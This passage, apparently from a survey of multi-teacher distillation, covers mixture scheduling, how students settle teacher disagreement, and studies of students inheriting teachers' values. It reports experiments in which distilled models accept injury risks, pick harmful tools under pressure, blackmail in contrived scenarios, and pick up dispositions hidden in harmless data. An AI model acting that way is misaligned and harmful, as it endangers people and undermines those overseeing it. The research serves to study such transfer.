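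Some of that improvement came from collecting answers in larger batches and making four updates from each. Before any rebalancing, this change raised the average score from 28.05 to 29.28, closing about 54% of the gap. That was slightly more than the gain from balancing the tokens.

They also checked whether the teachers disagreed. On 0.62% of tokens, the highest probability any teacher gave the student's word was more than 2.7 times the lowest. Removing the most disputed tokens from training made the scores worse, which suggests that conflict wasn't the main obstacle to skill. It doesn't show that conflict is harmless to conduct, since a few words at the start of an answer can determine whether the model refuses.

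A different scheduler, *D^3-MOPD*, changes how often it samples each domain and favours those that are still improving. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, give a version of its rule for K domains:

share of d = 1/(2K) + ½ softmax(u_d / τ)

Here u_d is high when the student's divergence from teacher d is still a large fraction of its starting value and is falling quickly. The softmax turns these numbers into shares, and τ controls how uneven the shares are. Half the prompts are always divided equally among the teachers.

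Suppose the divergence for mathematics is at 60% of its starting value and recently fell by 4%, programming is at 80% and fell by 1%, and refusals are at 30% but rising. Multiplying the remaining fraction by the recent fall gives 0.024, 0.008 and 0, and dividing by the largest gives u values of 1, 0.33 and 0. With τ = 0.5, the shares are 52%, 26% and 22%. Refusals get the fewest prompts even though the student is moving further from the teacher there. If training on mathematics were making the student less cautious, this rule would do little to stop it.

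*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* sets each domain's weight by comparing its current divergence with its lowest so far. If a domain's divergence rises from a low of 0.020 to 0.030, its weight increases by a factor that depends on the ratio between them (1.5), up to a limit. The researchers first tried a DoReMi-style rule, but a brief spike in the programming scores raised that domain's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, and it stayed high for the rest of the run. Their final version limits the effect of spikes and recalculates the weights from recent data instead of building on the previous weights.

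They also tested how the rules handle a faulty teacher by adding random noise to the programming teacher's probabilities partway through training. The *D^3-MOPD* rule cut programming to 17.9% of the prompts, while theirs kept it at 32.5% and left the student closer to its teacher. Keeping more programming prompts made sense here because random noise tends to average out, but if a teacher had a consistent bad habit, more prompts would reinforce it in the student.

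Researchers disagree about how much this scheduling helps. The table shows how much of the gap to its specialists each student closed. The studies define the gap differently, so figures are comparable only within a row. A figure above 100% means the student beat its specialists.

| Experiment | Fixed shares | Open-MOPD's changes | *D^3-MOPD* scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, larger batches | about 54% | 83.4% | not tested |
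| *D^3-MOPD*, four specialists | 63% | not tested | 97% |
| *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* | 83.6% | 105.6% | 106.5% |
| Chang and colleagues, own recipe | 67% | not tested | about 67% |
| Chang and colleagues, Open-MOPD recipe | about 42% | 27% | not tested |

In the third row, the researchers' own scheduler reached 118.1%. They chose the best checkpoint from each run using the same tests, which probably inflates the scores of every method in that row.

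The last two rows probably differ from the others because of where the student started. Chang and colleagues worked with five specialists in tasks that combine images and text, and started the student from an equal-weight merge of the specialists' parameters. It scored 67.6 before any distillation, about what the original base model reached after 200 updates. Fifty updates with equal shares raised it to 69.8, the same score that dynamic sampling reached. Even when the student started from the base model, equal shares scored slightly higher than dynamic sampling, 67.7 to 67.1. These comparisons used only one training run per setting, but they suggest that a developer who can merge the specialists first has little reason to add a scheduler to improve the student's skills.

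### What a weight chosen for skill does to conduct

All these methods evaluate a mixture by loss, divergence from the teachers or test scores. When one of them gives a teacher more weight because its mathematics is useful, it also gives more weight to that teacher's other habits, such as recommending the cheapest option regardless of safety. Open-MOPD's token balancing, for example, made each instruction-following token count about 48 times as much as a mathematics token, and that multiplier applies to the instruction-following teacher's habits as well as its skill.

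In these experiments, equal shares came within 0.2 points of the fitted weights on Llama 3.1-70B, and four ways of sampling the five image-and-text domains finished within about 0.3 points of one another. If several mixtures produce nearly the same skill, the developer can choose between them based on the students' conduct and lose little skill. She could train a student on each mixture, drop any that score more than a point below the best on skill, and compare the rest on a forced-choice test such as ManagerBench.

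She could also put conduct into the optimisation. Li and colleagues' objective allows a separate multiplier for each domain's loss, so she could count safety data three times as heavily as mathematics. That would still measure how well the student predicts safety text, which moved in the opposite direction from the safety tests on the 70B model. A more direct objective is

maximise skill(w), subject to harm avoidance(w) ≥ h

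where w is the set of weights and h is the lowest score she will accept.

This would be harder to optimise than loss. A validation set can hold millions of tokens, which makes small differences in loss visible, while a harm-avoidance score near 50% on 500 scenarios has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A few short trials could easily miss the effect of raising a teacher's share of the data from 20% to 25%. The ranking of mixtures on conduct may also differ between small trial models and the full-sized student. She would do better to compare a few clearly different mixtures at full size, and to record each teacher's actual share of both tokens and prompts, because a scheduler may have moved the shares far from those she set.

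## What the student does when its teachers disagree

Choosing the weights doesn't determine what the student will do when its teachers answer the same prompt differently. Suppose users send in weak poems and ask for feedback. Teacher A supplies 60% of the feedback examples. It criticises the poem in 80% of its replies, praises it in 1%, and says something noncommittal, such as "it has potential", in the other 19%. Teacher B supplies the remaining 40% of the examples, and its replies are 80% praise, 1% criticism and 19% noncommittal.

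### Four possible outcomes

The student may imitate one of its teachers at random each time it answers. If it fits the shuffled pool exactly, it criticises the poem 48% of the time, praises it 33% of the time and is noncommittal 19% of the time. A user who sends the same poem twice could easily get opposite verdicts.

The student may learn to favour a compromise that neither teacher usually gives. If both teachers score every answer by reverse KL, the student's target is the weighted geometric mean described earlier. If each kind of reply is treated as a single choice, that target is 49% noncommittal, 36% criticism and 15% praise. Each teacher gives the other's most common reply a probability of only 1%, which greatly lowers that reply's share of the target. The noncommittal reply becomes the most likely because neither teacher gives it such a low probability.

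The student may also learn to tell from the prompt which teacher is answering. If A's criticism came from a writing course and B's praise from a children's homework site, the student can learn to criticise adults and praise children. If the main difference is that A's prompts were better punctuated, it may learn to criticise people who punctuate well. The student can also use the words it has already written. Suppose A wrote 60% of the transcripts and B 40%, and A opens with "Thanks for sharing" 5% of the time and B 60%. B then wrote 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 89% of the transcripts with that opening, so a student that has just written it will continue mostly as B would.

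Finally, the student may follow the majority more strongly than the data do. The simplest cause is the sampling temperature τ, a setting that changes the student's probabilities q(y) when it writes:

q_τ(y) ∝ q(y)^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the student's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make its most likely answer even more likely. At zero, the student always gives that answer.

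| Temperature | Criticism | Praise | Noncommittal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If a student is flexible enough to match the pool, forward and reverse KL divergence give it the same target, an exact match. They lead to different students when the student can't represent everything its teachers do, which happens more often with robots than with language models.

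### Several people teaching one robot

Robots often learn from people who steer them by remote control. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a cup that some demonstrators pick up by the handle and others by the rim. Both grasps work, but a robot that averages the two may fail to grip the cup.

Suppose the student can only represent its choice of hand position with a single bell curve. Forward KL penalises it for leaving out either grasp, so the best curve is centred at the average position, between the handle and the rim. Reverse KL penalises it for reaching where no demonstrator reached, so if the grasps are far enough apart, the best curve covers only one of them.

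Operators differ in skill as well as style. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) describes a dataset of 300 demonstrations, 50 from each of six operators (two experienced, two adequate and two beginners), alongside 200 from a single experienced operator. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) notes that operators also have different preferences, so several actions may be right in the same situation. Ordinary imitation often averages these actions, and the result works badly. The paper's robot instead proposes several actions and learns to select one.

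Another approach, Diffusion Policy, starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of movements, so different noise can lead to different strategies. In the original paper, *Diffusion Policy* (2023), the robot learned both ways of doing a task and committed to one of them in each attempt. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a task in which the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position, turning it clockwise or anticlockwise. Every training batch contained equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise examples, but each of the ten policies, trained from different random seeds, could end up turning the block in one direction in nearly all its attempts. The more common direction varied between seeds, so neither was inherently easier.

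Equal weights therefore didn't guarantee that the student kept both strategies, and which one it kept could depend on chance. If something similar happens with values, a developer who trains only one student could attribute its values to her data when they were due to chance.

A policy that has lost one direction can still have a high success rate, since either direction solves the task. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compares policies of this type with simpler ones on 28 benchmarks and attributes their advantage mostly to adding noise and computing the action in several supervised steps. Better scores are therefore weak evidence that a policy preserves different strategies. *Physical AI* recommends measuring success separately for each strategy. It also recommends checking consistency, because a robot that has learned both grasps may still switch between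 them halfway.

### Mixing two groups' opinions

The most direct evidence on conflicting opinions comes from an October 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues. They built the eleven mixtures of survey answers described earlier, ranging from 0% to 100% of one group's majority opinion, for three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B.

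The researchers trained the models on half the questions, each reworded 25 ways. They then tested the models on the original wording of these "covered" questions and, separately, on the "uncovered" half. The agreement score is again the share of answers that match the first group's majority, out of those that match either group's. Amplification is how much further this score is from 0.5 than the first group's share of the training answers is. If Democrats were the first group and gave 60% of the training answers, a score of 0.75 would mean an amplification of 15 points.

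All five training paths began with SFT. Some continued with DPO, where each example paired the two groups' answers and marked one as preferred. Some used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those with above-average rewards. In this case the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the probability that the first group's opinion was the rewarded one equalled that group's share. In the longer paths, only the last stage favoured one group, and every earlier stage used a balanced mixture.

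The table averages the results over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures that contained both opinions in unequal amounts. On this scale, a model that always gave the larger group's opinion would score +25, one that matched the proportions in the mixture would score 0, and one that stayed neutral would score −25.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
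|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, the models amplified the imbalance in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path. On uncovered questions, they also moved towards the larger group, but usually by less than you would expect from the mixture. Most of that movement came as a group's share of the mixture rose from 30% to 70%, and more lopsided mixtures added little. The path mattered more than the model or the groups.

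The strong effect of DPO follows from its formula. If one of two answers is preferred in a share p of the examples, DPO's loss is lowest when

new odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1. With a 60/40 mixture and even starting odds, the new odds would be 1.5^10, about 58 to 1, so the model would give the larger group's answer 98% of the time. This is the same sharpening as sampling at a temperature of 0.1. Training may stop well before it reaches that point.

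GRPO ought to favour the majority too, since the more common opinion earns more reward on average. But if all eight of the model's answers choose the same option, they earn nearly the same reward and the model learns little. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why the order of DPO and GRPO matters. DPO makes the model very confident, so when GRPO follows, it has few differing answers to work with. When DPO comes last, it still amplifies the majority opinion because it doesn't depend on variety in the model's own answers.

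Some of the measured amplification may come from the agreement score, which counts only a model's most probable answer. A model that had learned an exact 60/40 split on every question would score 1.0, because its most probable answer would always be the larger group's. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. Amplification fell on all five paths, most for SFT, but didn't disappear.

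This check also has a weakness. It compares the model with each group's actual answers, which were often close, but the training data contained only majority answers. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans agree with a statement. A model that exactly learns a 60/40 mixture of the Democratic and Republican majority answers will agree with probability 0.6. That is higher than the Democrats' own 55%, so its second score will be 1.0. Neither score, then, cleanly separates a model that exaggerates its data from one that reproduces them. The distinction doesn't matter to users who see only the top answer.

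A more serious doubt is whether the models learned opinions at all. When the researchers listed the same options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too. The models had evidently learned, at least partly, to prefer certain option numbers. A habit of picking high numbers could also carry over to uncovered questions and look like a general political leaning. Other instruction-tuned models are also sensitive to option order, but here that sensitivity makes the results on uncovered questions weaker evidence that the models learned a value.

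Writing out their reasoning before choosing brought the models closer to the mixture of answers in their training data. They had trained on reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote to support each group's answer. Their agreement scores roughly matched the shares in the data, though each answer was still very confident. The scores may match because the reasoning commits the model to one side on each question, and the sides it takes across many questions add up to about the same proportions as the data.

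With SFT, adding up to five general-knowledge examples for every opinion example reduced amplification only slightly, and adding more than one brought no consistent further benefit. The student's lean depended mainly on the balance of views among the opinion examples. For the developer with the poems, adding mathematics solutions would probably do little to change how the student settles the disagreement.

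### How pooled preferences can choose a second choice

People who compare answers in pairs also disagree, and a common way of combining their choices can pick an answer that most of them rank second. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect judgements that one answer is better than another, fit a reward model that gives each answer a score, and train the language model to write answers with high scores. The usual assumption is that people prefer a to b with probability

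e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where u is the score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators disagree, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average share of wins against the alternatives.

Suppose 51% of annotators rank a over b over c, and 49% rank b over c over a.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
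|---|---|---|
| a | 51% against b, 51% against c | 51% |
| b | 49% against a, 100% against c | 74.5% |
| c | 49% against a, 0% against b | 24.5% |

Answer a is the first choice of a majority and beats each rival head to head, but fitting scores to this table gives b the highest score. This is because the best fit makes each answer's total of predicted wins equal its total of actual wins, and b has the most wins. The fitted model predicts that 67% of people prefer b to a, but only 49% do.

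Many people would call b the fairer choice, because nobody ranks it last, while 49% rank a last. But the developer may not realise that she has chosen a voting rule, and annotators who do can exploit it. If the 51% falsely report that they prefer c to b, b's average falls to 49%, c's rises to 50%, and a wins.

The rule also doesn't account for how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Say 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20. Mentioning it adds an average of 3.2 points per user, but the answer without it wins four comparisons out of five, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method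 can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many it has.

### When the student beats all its teachers

Disagreement can also make a student better than any of its teachers, an effect that gives *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) its title. The paper shows that this can't happen if every teacher is equally likely to answer any prompt and the student fits the pool and samples at temperature 1, because the student then scores the average of its teachers. A low temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Suppose three teachers each get 70% of questions right and make mistakes independently. The student is right 70% of the time at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it is right whenever at least two teachers are, which is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time.

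Researchers used chess to test whether a model can outperform its teachers. Each model learned to predict the next move from written records of human games, with no explanation of the rules, and saw only players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, a model almost always plays the move it gives the highest probability. At that setting, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't exceed its teachers, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data. Most of the benefit of the low temperature came in a small share of positions. A weak player may play reasonably until one bad blunder, but other players rarely make the same blunder in the same position, so the model usually gives a better move a higher probability.

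In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with made-up facts about fictional people and places, so they knew exactly what each simulated expert got wrong. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the student answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. The experts' errors were independent by design. Real people often share misconceptions, and a student that gives the most common answer will then repeat them.

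In that case a student can still do well if people write more about what they know. Lawyers comment on law more often than cryptographers do, so a student that learns what people usually say about law learns mostly from lawyers. Here, inferring from the prompt who is speaking helps the student. Abreu and colleagues show that, for two experts, this works only if the expert who knows more about a topic also tends to supply more of the examples on it.

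Teachers can make errors about chess or the name of a fictional capital city because these have right answers, but when teachers disagree about values, there may be no error to cancel. If 60% of annotators think a chatbot should criticise a weak poem and 40% think it should encourage the writer, a vote identifies the majority view, but nothing in the data shows that this view is right.

Some disagreement about values still comes from mistakes. An annotator may misread the poem or click the wrong button, and averaging helps with that. A developer can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from such slips by giving the same people the same items a few weeks later. Disagreements caused by slips will mostly disappear, while real differences of opinion will mostly remain. She can then resolve the slips by vote and decide separately how to handle the rest.

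Without that step, the mechanism that improves the chess player can make a value more extreme. If each teacher puts profit ahead of safety in 60% of one kind of case, and the student can't tell those cases from the rest, then at temperature 0 the student will put profit first every time. If the teachers did this in 40% of cases, the student would never do it.

Expertise is also harder to identify. In the college example, the low-income students know the most about what the grant is worth but supply only a fifth of the comparisons, so the condition for learning from the right expert is not met.

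### Ways to handle a disagreement

One remedy is to tag every training example with its source, such as "feedback from teacher A". A student that fits the data then learns each teacher's habits separately, and the developer chooses a tag when using the student. The closest working examples come from robotics. *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot model that learns from poor demonstrations and failures as well as good demonstrations. Each example's prompt includes its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes, and at run time the operator asks for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) adds text such as "quality level: 3" to the prompt. It then lets the robot practise, labels each attempt with the quality it achieved, and trains again to widen the range of quality levels.

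*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) notes that researchers have tried related labels in language-model pretraining. These labels mostly describe how well someone did a task, and everyone agrees that fewer mistakes are better. With tags for teachers' values, the developer would have to decide whose values to ask for. The student would also still be able to express the unwanted teacher's values, and a user who guessed the tag might trigger them.

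Developers can also remove one side of the disagreement from the training data. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) argues for this, using robots that learn to pick up a spoon. Some operators grip the edge of the spoon's head, which works for them, but the spoon may slip when the robot tries the same grip. Dropping an unreliable grip does little harm, but developers who drop one side of a moral disagreement are taking the other side.

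Routing each prompt to one teacher avoids conflicting targets, but updates from different teachers can still conflict. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* also runs each answer through the other teachers, gives less weight to tokens on which they conflict with the assigned teacher, and removes the conflicting part of an update. With teachers for mathematics, medicine and code, the student trained this way had the best average of the distilled students in all three domains. This method hasn't been tried on conduct.

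Another option is an explicit rule for conflicts. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes one for single tokens. If all the teachers give a token a higher probability than the student does, or all give it a lower one, the student moves toward them. If they conflict, the student follows the teacher for that subject, unless another teacher differs from the student in the opposite direction by more than a set amount, in which case the student doesn't change. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the subject's teacher gives it 0.60. If a second teacher gives it 0.28, the token becomes more likely, but if the second teacher gives it 0.10, the student's probability would probably stay at 0.30. On a question of values where the teachers strongly disagree, this rule would leave the student with whatever disposition it had before training.

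A plain-language rule, such as "point out the main weakness of a poem, and say what works", could go further. The developer could have both teachers' examples rewritten to follow it, or train the student on documents that explain it. The evidence for the second approach is indirect. Li and colleagues' cheese experiment suggests that a written reason can influence which value a student takes from ambiguous examples, but the conversations in that experiment didn't contradict one another.

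Finally, the developer can keep the spread of opinion instead of reducing it to one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores, with a wider range where people disagree. They used a public dataset in which half the comparisons favor helpful answers and half favor harmless ones, without telling the model which is which. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

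| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpful data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmless data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Recording the spread didn't help by itself, since the model did worse than the ordinary one when answers were scored by their average. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range did help, because it penalises answers that some of the comparisons count strongly against. This cut failures roughly in half but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. The rule is cautious, which suits jailbreaks because a harmful answer is usually worse than an unnecessary refusal. For the poems, it would favour the noncommittal reply, because neither side objects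 to it much.

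## Evidence on whether students take on a teacher's values

When two teachers disagree about a weak poem, their values show in the answers the student copies. The values of the developer's mathematics teacher are harder to see, because none of its solutions mentions profit or safety. Researchers have studied cases like this by taking a teacher with a known disposition, training a student on its answers to ordinary questions, and testing the student on something else. Nearly all of these experiments use one teacher at a time, so they don't show what a student takes on when that teacher supplies only part of the training data.

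### One teacher in two versions

In October 2026, Tang and Yen published the most tightly controlled of these experiments. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B, one to accept harm and one to avoid it, on the same 22 short scenarios, each of which stops at a decision. In one scenario, a change to a system carries a two percent chance of injuring someone. The harm-avoiding copy learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting copy learned to treat two percent as low enough to go ahead. While the training made one ending more probable, it also pushed the model's internal activity towards the other, so the model had to learn a preference strong enough to withstand the push.

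The first attempt trained a teacher to agree or disagree with personality statements. When asked for a direct answer, that teacher accepted harm in 73.7% of test scenarios, compared with 47.4% for the original model. But a control teacher trained on statements unrelated to safety or personality reached 65.3%, so about two thirds of the increase came from the agree-or-disagree format. This problem did not appear with the 22 scenarios, where a control teacher trained in the same format didn't differ significantly from the original model in harm avoidance.

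The teachers then answered 16,364 questions in science, mathematics and engineering, reasoning step by step. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that the original model, both altered copies and the control copy each answered correctly at least once. From these they built three training sets, one from each of the original, harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers, with the same questions and only correct answers. None of the sets contained a harmful request or a refusal. They trained three smaller models on each set: Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B (from the French company Mistral) and Granite-4.1-8B (from IBM). None of these models has the same base model as the teachers.

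The table shows how often each student avoided harm in ManagerBench, the forced-choice test described earlier.

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Each student's scores follow the same order as the teachers'. The two altered teachers were 31.4 points apart, and the pairs of students they taught were 27.7, 15.2 and 23.5 points apart, which is between about half and nearly nine tenths of the teachers' gap. Tang and Yen retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Granite with two more random seeds, and the average gaps over three seeds were 23.2 and 19.6 points. The first run produced the largest gap for both students, but the smallest of the six gaps was still 16.7 points.

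Ministral and Granite avoided harm more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than they had before. Ministral's increase is consistent with inheriting the teacher's disposition, because the teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of scenarios and Ministral had started at only 14.0%. A developer who compared Ministral before and after training would have seen an improvement, but wouldn't have known that the original teacher would have improved it more.

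Part of the change was greater caution that wasn't specific to injuries. After learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, Qwen2.5-7B became less willing to sacrifice cheap objects for the goal, doing so in 85.4% of the control scenarios instead of 93.5%.

In one test scenario, a model that runs a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students, one with a harm-accepting teacher and one with a harm-avoiding teacher, listed much the same costs and benefits. The harm-accepting teacher's student chose the faster routes and pointed out that leading organisations had already accepted such risks. The other student said even a 5% chance was a serious ethical concern and kept the safe routes. Both students noticed the danger, so a failure to understand the situation is unlikely to explain their different choices.

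The difference also appeared in the models' actions. In PropensityBench, where the legitimate way to finish a task keeps failing, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite were more likely to pick the harmful tool after learning from the harm-accepting teacher. This held under all six kinds of pressure in the test when the tool's name made the harm obvious, but the results were less uniform when the name sounded harmless.

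### Weaker results from the same experiment

Tang and Yen repeated the procedure with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and the students took on much less of their teachers' values. The two teachers were 26.8 points apart in harm avoidance. Their Qwen2.5-7B students were 13.6 points apart, their Ministral students 6.0 and their Granite students 0.3. The original Mistral teacher's Qwen student avoided harm in 26.6% of scenarios, less often than the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen student, which did so in 30.8%.

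The researchers didn't isolate the cause. A close relationship between teacher and student doesn't seem to be enough, since Ministral took on more from the Qwen teachers than from the Mistral teachers, which come from the same company as Ministral. A developer can't assume from one strong result that another pair of models will behave the same way.

The altered teachers had no consistent effect on how often their students refused requests. But the teachers hardly differed in how often they refused, so there was almost no difference for the students to take on. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5% and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%.

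Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, did alter the teachers' responses to harmful requests, and found that the students changed too. They steered two teachers by different amounts, trained students only on harmless data, and tested the students on 100 jailbreak prompts. Transfer was robust from both teachers, though with Llama-2 it appeared only once the steering passed a sharp threshold. Refusal behaviour can evidently pass to a student in some conditions, and Tang and Yen's results aren't good evidence against that.

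### When the teacher only gives scores

Tang and Yen also tested on-policy distillation, the method that several companies use to combine specialist teachers. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite wrote their own answers to the 6,943 questions, and a Qwen3-32B teacher only scored these answers. Averaged over three seeds, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios after training with the harm-accepting teacher's scores and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding teacher's. Granite's figures were 33.4% and 42.5%.

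The Qwen student had started at about 35%, so nearly all of its shift came from the harm-accepting teacher. The gaps were smaller than when the students trained on the teachers' text, but the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) was also only a tenth as high, and the researchers hadn't tuned it, so the smaller gaps don't show that scoring is safer. The experiment does show that a teacher can pass on a disposition without writing the text the student trains on.

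*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a habit unrelated to values. The teacher and student were Qwen models that read both images and text, with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters. On geometry problems, the teacher failed to finish 22% of its solutions within the length limit. After training on 900 problems, a student that learned from the teacher's correct solutions finished 76% of its test answers, while one that learned from the teacher's scores finished 63%. Further training the first student with the teacher's scores lowered its completion rate from 76% to 62%.

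The losses were concentrated on the problems that the teacher left unfinished. Before training, the student finished 35% of these. Training on correct solutions raised this to 45%, but training on scores lowered it to 20%. On the problems the teacher did finish, training on scores raised the student's completion rate slightly, from 73% to 75%. Yang and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the teacher caused the failures, since that would require a comparison with a teacher trained to finish.

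Filtering for correct solutions helped because it removed any solution that lacked an answer. A disposition towards harm isn't visible in a science answer in this way, so Tang and Yen's students could take it on from correct answers alone.

### Political and religious leanings

Liu and colleagues gave their teachers opinions rather than a disposition towards harm, by training versions of Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of survey answers, as in the experiment on conflicting opinions. For each pair of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, they chose one teacher that leaned towards each group. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets: WinoGrande (picking which of two options fits a sentence), MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and GSM8K (the school mathematics problems). The researchers trained three small base models on the answers from one set at a time and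 gave the resulting students the opinion survey.

The measure of transfer was the difference between the agreement scores of two students with opposite teachers. If one student scores 0.56 in favour of the first group and the other 0.47, the gap is 0.09. The gap was positive for every kind of teacher training, set of questions, pair of groups and student model, including on survey questions the teachers hadn't trained on. Students took on religious leanings most strongly, and of the three student models, Qwen3-1.7B took on the least.

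How the teachers were trained also affected how much their students inherited. Liu and colleagues picked teachers with similar agreement scores, meaning they looked about equally partisan on a survey. Even so, teachers trained by SFT and then GRPO passed on the most, and those trained by SFT and then DPO passed on the least.

This result is harder to interpret because these models also learned from the survey data to prefer certain option numbers, and some of what passed to the students may have been that preference. WinoGrande answers are option numbers, so they could easily pass it on. Worked solutions to GSM8K problems contain no options to choose from, so the positive gap there is better evidence. But the survey still asked the students for an option number, and reversing the order of its options would help show whether they had learned an opinion or a preference for a number.

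A gap between two students also doesn't show how much either one changed. One teacher could account for nearly all of the gap, as with Qwen2.5-7B in the scoring experiment.

### Traits passed between Gemini models

Tang and Yen and Liu and colleagues put the traits into their teachers on purpose. Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked with traits that had appeared in its own models during ordinary development. The team describes the work as an informal research update, posted on 14 June 2026 as Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*

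The team examined three traits. Date confusion means doubting that the year is 2026 when summarising a document with that date. Blackmail means threatening someone in a highly contrived scenario that gives the model the opportunity. Negative emotion means expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong. Another model rates this distress from 0 to 10.

The researchers started with the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash. They took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied only which models wrote the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one set, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 wrote another, and GLM 5.1 wrote a third. The fourth was Olmo's original set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

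The student that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion and blackmail, while the student that learned from Olmo's original answers largely didn't. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the students' scores also rose and fell with their teachers', but didn't match them. Students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail. Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, but stayed roughly the same whichever teacher wrote the answers.

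The team also looked for the answers that caused these behaviors. Only 540 of the 10,000 prompts involved role-play, but using Gemini's answers for those and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce blackmail. Reversing this removed the blackmail, while deleting the 540 prompts had almost no effect. The same pattern held for date confusion and the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date.

Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini readily plays roles and that its student inherits this readiness, which leads it to play the blackmailer. If so, the student may not have inherited a willingness to make real threats. The blackmail score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the two would call for different fixes.

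A model might also avoid blackmail just because it fails to notice the opportunity, which is probably why the original Olmo model scored so low. This explains less about the Gemini student taught with Olmo's answers, which noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others and was the least likely to resort to blackmail when it did notice.

A companion post, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, reports that most of Gemini's safety-related traits come from pre-training and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. That would make the source of the SFT answers especially important. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other model families. A commenter on the post offered another explanation, that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak.

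### The same method with open models

Outsiders can't rerun the Gemini experiments, but *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) tried a similar method with models anyone can download. It used 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo collection, with teachers and students from different model families.

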